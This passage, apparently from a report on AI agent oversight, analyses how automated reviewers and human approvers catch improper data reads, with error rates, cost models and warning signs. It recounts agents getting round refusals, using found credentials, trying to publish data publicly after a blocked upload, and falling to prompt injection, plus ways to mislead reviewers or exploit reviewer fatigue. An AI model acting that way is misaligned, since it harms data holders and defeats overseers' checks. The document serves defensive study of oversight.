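When a rule escalates a proper read, someone has to stop and answer the request. That person may complain, and the interruption appears in the program's log. The agent often completes its task if the rule misses an improper read. The data is still where its holder left it, and the holder's services keep running. The Eurasia Review article argues that this is why people give too little weight to unauthorised reads.

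None of the Indian organisations detected the access themselves. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. The Australian investigation is also examining why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Reads made with a valid credential are especially hard to notice. Rajesh Chhabra of the security firm Acronis says they set off no alarms (quoted in Aryan, 2026, *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*). Acronis sells products for this problem, but his claim is plausible because a request with a valid key shows a server little sign of an attack.

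CERT-In's finding may exaggerate how rarely victims notice, because it is based on cases that AI companies reported, which may leave out organisations that spotted an agent and blocked it. The figures also miss reads that neither the AI company nor the victim noticed, and this larger gap makes victims seem to notice more often than they do. The known cases come from companies that kept detailed records, searched them and chose to disclose what they found.

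This can mislead an operator who adjusts a rule according to the errors it hears about. In the earlier hypothetical week, the rule produced about 50 unnecessary requests and missed one improper read. Over a year, that adds up to about 2,600 unnecessary requests and 52 misses. If only one miss in twenty is ever discovered, the operator learns of two or three a year and sees roughly 1,000 unnecessary requests for each known miss, when the true ratio is 50 to 1.

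Staff who are tired of the requests will ask for a looser rule, and the operator's figures will seem to support them. If the looser rule misses two improper reads a week instead of one, known misses rise from about three a year to about five. An operator could easily attribute that increase to chance. To estimate the real number, it has to check a sample of the reads that went ahead without review while it still has the logs.

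## How well people and automated reviewers judge an agent's requests

Holding reads for review prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects improper ones, and people often approve them. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands. An automated reviewer caught far more of the same commands. But automated reviewers do much worse on ambiguous requests, and the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex don't check most of the files an agent opens.

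### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed.

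The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
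|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers on every command would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. An operator therefore gains little by adding a person behind an automated reviewer if that person is as inattentive as these testers.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed level. Some of the testers' decline may reflect differences between them, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

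Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers may also have been less careful than developers whose own projects were at risk. Because the comparison covers only dangerous commands, it doesn't show how often either kind of reviewer stops safe ones. Many improper reads are also harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command, since a request to open a colleague's notes looks much like a request to open the user's own.

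### What users do outside the experiment

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most requests are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This is more telling because they have probably read the plans they reject, though they may reject them for wanting something different rather than for being dangerous.

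Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point turned the checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its checks off.

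For many users, then, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is a quick click or no review at all.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so users who follow that advice have more chances of a serious accident in manual mode.

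Researchers studied this habit long before AI agents existed. They call it habituation, the tendency to respond less to a warning the more often it appears. Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permissions list when installing a phone app. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked past about 70 per cent of warnings about a site's security certificate, but under a quarter of warnings about malware or phishing. People can therefore take warnings seriously, but they may have learned to ignore certificate warnings because these often appear on harmless sites.

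### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a separate model, by default Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order in which Claude Code handles each proposed action:

1. It applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. While auto mode is on, it suspends allow rules broad enough to permit any script.
2. It lets through read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions.
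3. It sends almost everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions.

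Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's explanations and the tool results as well. The reviewer then did worse on a test of overeager actions, possibly because the explanations influenced its decisions. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

Without the results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that asks to cancel "job abc123" found that ID in a query or made it up. The current version also leaves out file reads and searches, so if the purchasing assistant opens a payroll table and later proposes an upload, the reviewer has no record of the read. It has to recognise the private data from the upload command or the user's messages.

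The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. This is quick and takes little compute, and most actions pass. If the model flags an action, it considers the same material again in the second stage, but reasons before deciding.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user to approve the action. If the user approves, auto mode resumes. This brings in a person when an agent keeps trying to exceed a limit, or when the reviewer keeps misunderstanding the task. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said an unattended run would end at that point. Under the current rules, an unattended agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

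### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic had published its first error rates by April 2026, when the reviewer was an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company measured false alarms on ordinary actions by its own employees and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
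|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had correctly stopped. An operator who cared only about catching dangerous actions could use the first stage alone, but that would also stop about one ordinary action in twelve.

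The 17 per cent figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A reviewer can make the same mistake with private reads. A manager who asks an assistant to fix a login error has not agreed to let it try a colleague's password. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions,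 but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, though the later experiment suggests that few people check that carefully.

The reviewer has since improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks adding synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against the attacks that succeeded, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

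### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

Codex runs the agent in a sandbox and requires review only when the agent asks to go beyond it, such as by using a blocked network connection or editing a file outside the permitted folders. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user.

That agent gets more information than Anthropic's reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent sees the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. The extra information should help it judge whether a file or job belongs to the user, but also exposes it to planted instructions and to the main agent's account of events. If Auto-review refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty within one turn, Codex stops the turn. A user can override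 a refusal for one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too and may refuse again.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

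To estimate false alarms, OpenAI ran Auto-review on requests that users had already approved. Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of them, so its false-alarm rate is about 0.9 per cent if the users were right each time. It missed 9.7 per cent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and 0.7 per cent of synthetic prompt injections. The miss rate for prompt injections was about 10 per cent when OpenAI also counted attacks that deleted or altered data, but OpenAI considers most of those extra misses too minor to block.

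These figures don't show whether Auto-review is better than auto mode. OpenAI used synthetic overeager cases, which may be easier to recognise than the real ones Anthropic used. OpenAI also measured false alarms only on requests to leave the sandbox, which are more likely to look suspicious than ordinary actions.

Trajectory Labs ran both products on the same prompt injections in the July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model with no reviewer, and 5.83 per cent of the time with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore prevented roughly 70 per cent of the attacks that would have worked, well below its catch rate in OpenAI's own test. None succeeded against Claude with auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so that result reflects the Claude models more than their reviewer. Anthropic adds that OpenAI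 had just released a new version of Auto-review, which might do better.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. A model that hid its intentions could also make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

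*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose is clear but whose limits are not. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster that also runs similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone. The researchers wrote 128 such requests, including some to delete old code branches, restart services and remove stored files. For each, they listed in advance what the agent was allowed to touch.

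The agent made 253 attempts to change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised attempts, a false-alarm rate of 19.8 per cent.

This is far worse than the 17 per cent Anthropic reported, partly because many of the actions never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or removing a file, it often edited the file that recorded them. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, so it let through all 93 such edits, including 51 improper ones. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3 per cent of the improper ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the proper ones.

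The remaining difference comes mostly from the choice of cases. Anthropic used mistakes from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues paired permitted and forbidden targets that differed only in a detail such as the owner's name. Auto mode's reviewer often can't check that detail because it doesn't receive tool results. Ji and colleagues suggest that it checks for sweeping actions instead. It missed 94.4 per cent of improper actions when the request named a single target and 77.6 per cent when it covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks explains part of that gap. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

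The test was limited to simulated systems and a single agent model, with one run for each request. A Claude model judged whether each action was proper, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. No people reviewed the same requests, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

The warning is still important for private reads, where permission often depends on the same kind of detail. For example, an assistant may be allowed to open one department's contracts but not another's, and two contracts in neighbouring folders may have almost identical names.

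### Commands that hide what they read

A reviewer who sees only the text of a command may not know which files it will open. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script called "check-deps.py", which came with the project. The name suggests that the script checks the project's software dependencies, but it also opens a file of passwords and tries to send them to an outside server.

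Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox with no network connection before anyone approves it, and withholds the output from the agent. A reviewing model then gets a short report of what the command did, including any password files it opened and any connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state, and the agent never sees the output. The reviewer can therefore judge a private read by what the command opened. Caper can't do this for a mailbox or database on another system, because the sandbox can't reach it.

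In a test of 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 19.7 per cent with no reviewer, 14.8 per cent with auto mode and 6.7 per cent with Caper. A further test paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that used the same command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions when it had the full conversation but no report of the command's effects, and 1.0 per cent when it had the report. Stricter instructions couldn't have achieved this, because without the report the reviewer couldn't tell the two versions apart. But the hidden harm in these pairs was deleted or overwritten files, so the result is only indirect evidence about reads.

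Wu and colleagues were testing their own design. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, and a different model might have caught more or less. They left Codex out of the comparison because Auto-review checks only requests that leave the workspace, and most of the harms in their tests would never have reached it.

### Why most blocked requests can be proper

Even a reviewer with a very low false-alarm rate may stop more proper requests than improper ones, because there are so many more proper requests to stop. Suppose that 10,000 requests reach auto mode's reviewer and 20 of them are improper. At the first published rates, a 17 per cent miss rate and a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate:

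- caught: 20 × 0.83 = 16.6
- missed: 20 × 0.17 = 3.4
- false alarms: 9,980 × 0.004 = 39.9

The reviewer blocks about 57 requests, of which about 17 are improper. The share of blocks that are correct is 16.6 ÷ (16.6 + 39.9), or 29 per cent. That share depends heavily on how common improper requests are, as well as on the reviewer:

| Reviewer | Improper requests in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
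|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 20 | 17 | 40 | 29% |
| First stage alone | 20 | 19 | 848 | 2% |
| Both stages | 200 | 166 | 39 | 81% |

If every blocked request went to a person, seven in ten would be proper at the lower rate of improper requests, and the person might learn to approve them all. With the first stage alone, 49 in 50 would be proper. Auto mode avoids most of this problem by returning blocked requests to the agent instead of a person. Anthropic points out that a false alarm then usually leads to one retry.

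A person who reviewed all 10,000 requests and did as well as the average tester would catch about three of the 20. The catch rate therefore affects whether sending a request to a person is worth the cost to the operator.

### What these rates leave out about private reads

A reviewer's catch rate applies only to the requests it reviews. Suppose a reviewer catches 83 per cent of the improper requests it reviews, but 15 of the 20 improper requests are file reads that skip review. It catches about four of the other five, so the whole system catches about 20 per cent.

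Both products let many reads skip review. Auto-review doesn't check reads of files that Codex's default sandbox already lets the agent open. In auto mode, Claude Code opens most files without asking, even outside the folders the user is working in. It does ask the first time the agent uses its file tools outside those folders, but not again if the user chooses to keep allowing such reads. In background sessions and unattended runs, it doesn't ask at all. Users can instead block all file-tool reads outside those folders.

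Auto mode's default rules cover some private reads. The reviewer is supposed to block commands that print a live password, use a location the operator has listed as sensitive, or read the host machine's credentials. But these rules, and any limits the user states in conversation, work only when a request reaches the reviewer. If a manager tells the agent to stay out of the personnel folder, the reviewer should treat that as a reason to block, but it won't check an ordinary file read. The instruction can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule.

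None of the tests of auto mode or Auto-review gives a separate miss rate or false-alarm rate for private reads. They mostly concern destructive commands and attempts to send data out. Ji and colleagues excluded read-only actions from their count because they don't change anything. So an operator can't treat 17 per cent, or any of the other figures, as the share of improper reads that a reviewer would miss.

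The closest evidence comes from a test of access decisions in general. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 requests, each with a written access policy and the relevant facts. The requests came from public examples for two programs that enforce such policies, OpenFGA and Cedar, which also supplied the correct answers.

| Model | Correct decisions | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests refused (of 767) |
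|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | Not given separately | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | Not given separately |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request, letting a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Safeguard, a model that OpenAI built to apply written policies, refused to let a user named Diana see an expense claim she had submitted. When the researchers required both models to approve a request, the pair avoided the wrong approval but refused another 171 permitted requests, so adding a second reviewer can block far more permitted requests than forbidden ones.

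In a separate set of 160 requests, the researchers asked models to give their reasons in a fixed structure. Qwen3.5-9B failed to give a usable answer to about three-quarters of them. The system blocked those requests by default, so a simple count of blocked requests would have made the model look careful. An operator evaluating a reviewer should count failures like these separately from refusals.

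The best result in this test shows that a model can judge access well when it has a clear policy and all the facts. Auto mode's reviewer often has neither, because the user hasn't written down who may see what and the reviewer doesn't see tool results. If an operator has a complete policy that OpenFGA or Cedar can apply, it should let that program decide, because the program applies the policy exactly. Models and people are more useful for reads that the policy doesn't settle, such as opening a colleague's correspondence to answer a manager's request for a supplier's history.

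## Deciding which reads go to a person

People catch only a small share of an agent's improper requests, and that share falls as they have more requests to review. An operator therefore has to choose which reads to send to a person, based on how likely a read is to be improper, how much harm it could do and how much a review would help. For most agents, it is better to ask when a warning sign appears than to ask about every private or credentialed read. It is also better to refuse a few very dangerous reads without asking anyone.

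### Five policies in use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen paused during a task to ask for approval, but they differed in what caused the pause. An operator can have the agent ask before every credentialed read, before reading certain classes of data, before any action that can't be undone, once per source, or only when a warning sign appears.

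The eight reads in the comparison of box suppliers show how these policies differ. An attentive reviewer would probably refuse three of the reads: the colleague's mailbox, the settings file that holds passwords, and the storage bucket at a guessed address.

| Policy: ask about | Questions for the eight reads | Which of the three it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Every credentialed read | 4 | Mailbox |
| Certain classes of data | 4, or 5 if the logged-in price page shows a discount | Mailbox and settings file |
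| Actions that nobody can undo | 0 | None |
| Each source once | 7 on the first run, then 0 | All three, but only on the first run |
| Reads with a warning sign | 3 | All three |

The last row assumes that the signs include a colleague's data, stored credentials and guessed addresses. The reads are hand-picked, so the counts illustrate the policies but don't measure them.

A rule that a person must review every credentialed read is easy to apply but often flags the wrong reads. In the supplier comparison, the program under this rule would stop to ask before using a public statistics service but would open the file of passwords without asking. In the survey, ChatGPT's Actions feature, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, came close to this policy by asking before every outside call.

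Using the class of data to decide when to ask a person works better, provided the operator can recognise the data from its location. Claude Code supports this with ask rules for particular files and folders. Anthropic warns that a rule for .env files covers only the folder where the agent started and everything below it, so the user has to anchor the rule at the root of the file system to cover the whole machine. This kind of rule misses the storage bucket because the bucket's address doesn't show what it contains.

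Many schemes sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one that also considers how much damage an action could do. The program blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. UT Austin's slides have five tiers, and the highest, which includes deleting data, requires two people or an emergency override. Reads usually go in the lowest tier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends one mode for sensitive work and for users who want to review every action, but even that mode lets Claude Code read without asking unless the user or organisation has set an exception. An operator could instead sort reads by whether anyone can undo the disclosure. Payroll reads would then move to the highest tier, but the operator would in effect be sorting by data class.

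Asking once per source reduces repeated requests for approval. Wang and colleagues report that several of these products, including Claude Code and Manus, let users save an approval so that the program doesn't ask again. Each saved approval widens what the agent can reach, and none of the products had a systematic way to narrow it again. If a manager lets an assistant into a shared mailbox to find one message, the assistant may still have access months later. Ending each approval with the task avoids this, but users then have to answer more requests.

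Under a warning-sign policy, the agent works alone until the program detects a specific risk. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as examples. Codex uses a simple version, in which the warning sign is a request to leave the sandbox. Wang and colleagues also describe RTBAS, a research system that estimates each action's risk. Its developers reported that it stopped every targeted attack with a 2 per cent loss in useful work, but no product in the survey had adopted it.

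### What the cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. It gives system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of where mistakes can do serious harm.

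The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They don't name reads among these examples, but a payroll read can rank high on impact and low on reversibility. The example of outgoing traffic supports checking private data before it leaves.

The agencies want an agent to stop and escalate by default when it is uncertain. An agent that applied this literally to reads could ask a person about every file whose status it can't determine. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave few private reads to review. A firm that uses an agent on contracts or payroll has gone beyond that advice, so the guidance is of little help in deciding which private reads a person should review.

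The guidance is firm that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. *Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) supports this by showing that even models from the same family can differ widely in when they escalate. The experiment had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on each prediction or escalate it. The models were also told how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when that accuracy was about 53 per cent, while for GPT-5-nano the figure was 91 per cent.

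The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. They improved when the researchers told them the penalty for a mistake and let them reason for longer. GPT-5-mini then chose the option with the lower penalty 87 per cent of the time, up from 65 per cent. None of the eight models was judging permissions, and newer models may behave differently. Operators who let an agent decide when to ask are still accepting a threshold they haven't chosen and probably haven't measured.

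*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Including sensitivity is useful because it covers reads that change nothing. It would also relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That is risky for private reads, because operators rarely learn about the improper reads they missed and may mistake the lack of reports for reliability.

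### When a review is worth its cost

An operator can compare allowing, escalating and refusing a read by estimating six quantities:

- p, the chance that the read is improper
- L, the loss if an improper read goes ahead
- d, the reviewer's catch rate
- c, the cost of one review, including any delay
- f, the share of proper reads that the reviewer wrongly refuses
- B, the value of a proper read to the task

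The average cost of each choice is:

- allow: pL
- escalate: c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB
- refuse: (1 − p)B

Sending a read to a person takes the reviewer's time, and the reviewer still lets some improper reads through and refuses some proper ones. Refusing a read outright prevents all the loss from an improper read but gives up the value of a proper one.

Escalating is cheaper than allowing when pdL, the loss that the reviewer prevents, is greater than c + (1 − p)fB. If the reviewer never refuses a proper read, f is zero and the condition becomes:

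p > c/(dL)

Suppose that a review costs $2, or two minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, and that an improper read causes a loss of $10,000. If a proper read is worth $50, the cheapest choice depends on p as follows:

| Catch rate | Allow if p is below | Ask a person if p is between | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.02% | 0.02% and 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 13.6% | 0.15% | 0.15% and 0.55% | 0.55% |
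| 5% | 0.40% | 0.40% and 0.50% | 0.50% |

The boundary between asking and refusing is (B − c)/((1 − d)L + B), again with f at zero. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, which measured them for auto mode, the average tester, and testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Reviewers may do better or worse on reads. The top row represents a person as accurate as auto mode, since auto mode itself costs far less than $2 a check.

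A reviewer with a 5 per cent catch rate is hardly ever worth asking, because the operator does almost as well by allowing reads below about 0.5 per cent and refusing the others. When L is much larger than B, a review can be the cheapest choice only if the proper read is worth more than roughly c/d. This threshold is about $2.25 for the most accurate reviewer in the table, $15 for the average tester and $40 for the tired one.

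Review is less useful when people wrongly refuse proper reads. If the average tester also refused 2 per cent of proper reads, the threshold at which asking a person becomes better than allowing the read would rise from 0.15 to 0.22 per cent.

This reasoning goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. The same rule applies to an agent's reads if the reviewer never makes a mistake. The catch rate is then 1 and f is zero, so the operator should ask instead of allowing the read whenever p is greater than c/L.

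Later research on learning to defer covers systems that can pass a case to a human expert, who may also be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju credit Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with work in this area. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that existing methods assumed the expert performs equally well all day. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. Their system considers how many cases the person has already taken before passing on another. It was more accurate than earlier methods on image classification, although the human experts in the test were simulated.

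### Questions compete for attention

The cost comparison treats each read separately, which can lead to far too many reviews. In the hypothetical week of 1,000 reads, 10 are improper, so the average p is 1 per cent. If each improper read caused a loss of $10,000, an operator who applied that average to every read would send all 1,000 to a person.

Turan (2026) found a similar result in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan penalised missing the most dangerous actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 questions and loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further question, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Escalating every action let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Escalating only 64 per cent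 of the actions reduced that share to 42 per cent.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and doesn't show how real people behave. About two-thirds of the actions in the set needed approval or blocking, which helps explain why the best escalation rate was so high. An operator whose agent makes one improper read in a hundred shouldn't copy that rate.

The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. A malicious request sent after 50 harmless ones succeeded 40 per cent of the time under a policy that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, but never under one that escalated 26 per cent. The second policy also failed once the attacker sent enough harmless requests first.

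The results from Anthropic's testers allow a comparison based on real people. Suppose that a narrow rule sends a person 30 per cent of the improper reads, with few enough questions to keep the catch rate at the testers' early level of 17 per cent. A broad rule sends every read, and the catch rate falls to their later level of 5 per cent:

- narrow rule: 0.30 × 0.17 = 5.1 per cent of improper reads caught
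- broad rule: 1.00 × 0.05 = 5.0 per cent caught

The narrow rule catches slightly more improper reads than the broad rule and produces far fewer questions. If it also stops 3 per cent of the proper reads in the hypothetical week, it produces about 33 questions, which cost $66 at $2 each, compared with 1,000 questions and $2,000 for the broad rule.

This comparison assumes that people judge reads as well as they judge dangerous commands, and that the number of prompts, not differences between testers, caused the decline. It also assumes that a reviewer under the broad rule catches only 5 per cent of improper reads from the first question onward. If the reviewer instead caught 17 per cent during the first 50 questions, the average over 1,000 would be 5.6 per cent, and the narrow rule would have to cover at least 33 per cent of the improper reads to match it. The two rules are therefore about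 equally protective, and the clear advantage of the narrow one is that the reviewer has fewer questions to answer.

Both rules miss about 19 in 20 improper reads, so an operator can't rely on either without also limiting credentials and outgoing data. If clearer questions raised reviewers' catch rate to 50 per cent of the improper reads they see, the narrow rule would catch 15 per cent of all improper reads.

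An operator can also include the reviewer's lost attention in the cost of a question. If the catch rate falls evenly from 17 to 5 per cent over 50 questions, each question lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose ten more questions follow in the session, each about a read with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10,000 loss. One unnecessary question then adds 10 × $100 × 0.0024 = $2.40 in expected losses, which is more than the cost of the reviewer's time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that time pressure can also make reviews worse, so this estimate may be low for a reviewer in a hurry.

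Some products reduce approval prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code produced 84 per cent fewer prompts when it could run sandboxed commands without approval. Skipping approval is safe only if the sandbox also keeps the agent away from private files that the task doesn't need.

### Six warning signs

A good warning sign is much more common before improper reads than before proper ones, and the program can detect it before the read. Six signs are worth considering: an earlier refusal, a credential the agent found, another person's data, a source unrelated to the task, an unusual volume of reads, and untrusted content in the agent's context.

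A refusal may mean that someone has set a limit, and the agent's next request may be an attempt to get around it. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. But expired links and mistyped addresses also produce refusals, so the program should hold the next request for review only if the agent tries another way to reach the same data, not if it moves on to a different public page.

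A found credential is any key that the operator did not issue to the agent. The program can usually block the agent from using it without asking anyone. Attempts to search a password file or the computer's environment variables for keys fall in the same category.

The program can recognise another person's data by checking who owns the account or folder. This matters because the user can't consent for someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while trying to book gym classes for its user. The agent changed a record rather than reading one, but the other customer had not agreed to either. The directorate recommends human review particularly when an agent deals with other users or third-party services.

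The program can detect an unrelated source by comparing the agent's request with the template for the task. A supplier comparison normally needs prices and contracts, not medical records or an address that the agent guessed. Unrelated sources are harder to detect when the user asks for something new, so the program may need an automated reviewer to compare the source with the user's request.

An unusual volume of reads can reveal a problem that no single read would. If a comparison normally involves five contracts, the program can hold the request for the twentieth. This may catch an agent copying a whole folder it has permission to read. It won't catch an agent that takes a few private files at a time, and it will interrupt legitimate large tasks.

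Untrusted content is too common to be a useful sign of an improper read by itself. Suppose that in the hypothetical week, 8 of the 10 improper reads and 600 of the 990 proper ones come after the agent has opened a web page or an outsider's email. Only 8 of those 608 reads, or 1.3 per cent, are improper, barely more than the 1 per cent of all reads that are improper. If 3 improper and 3 proper reads involve a found credential, half of those reads are improper. Untrusted content is more useful when combined with another sign, for example when the agent opens an outsider's message and then requests a private file that the user's task doesn't call for.

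The incidents already described allow a rough test of the six signs:

| Case | Sign before the improper read | Would the program have held it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | The portal had refused the agent, which then tried another way in | Yes |
| FBI statistics requested with other people's keys | Found credential | Yes |
| Indian firms' systems opened with exposed credentials | Found credential | Yes |
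| Indian firms' cloud services with overly broad permissions | Perhaps an unrelated source | Unclear |
| Search for access tokens after a login error | Earlier refusal and a search for credentials | Yes |
| Private GitHub repositories opened after an attacker's public issue | Untrusted content and an unrelated source | Yes |
| Settings file that a project's instructions told an assistant to open | None | No |
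| EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Untrusted email, retrieved along with the private files | Probably too late |

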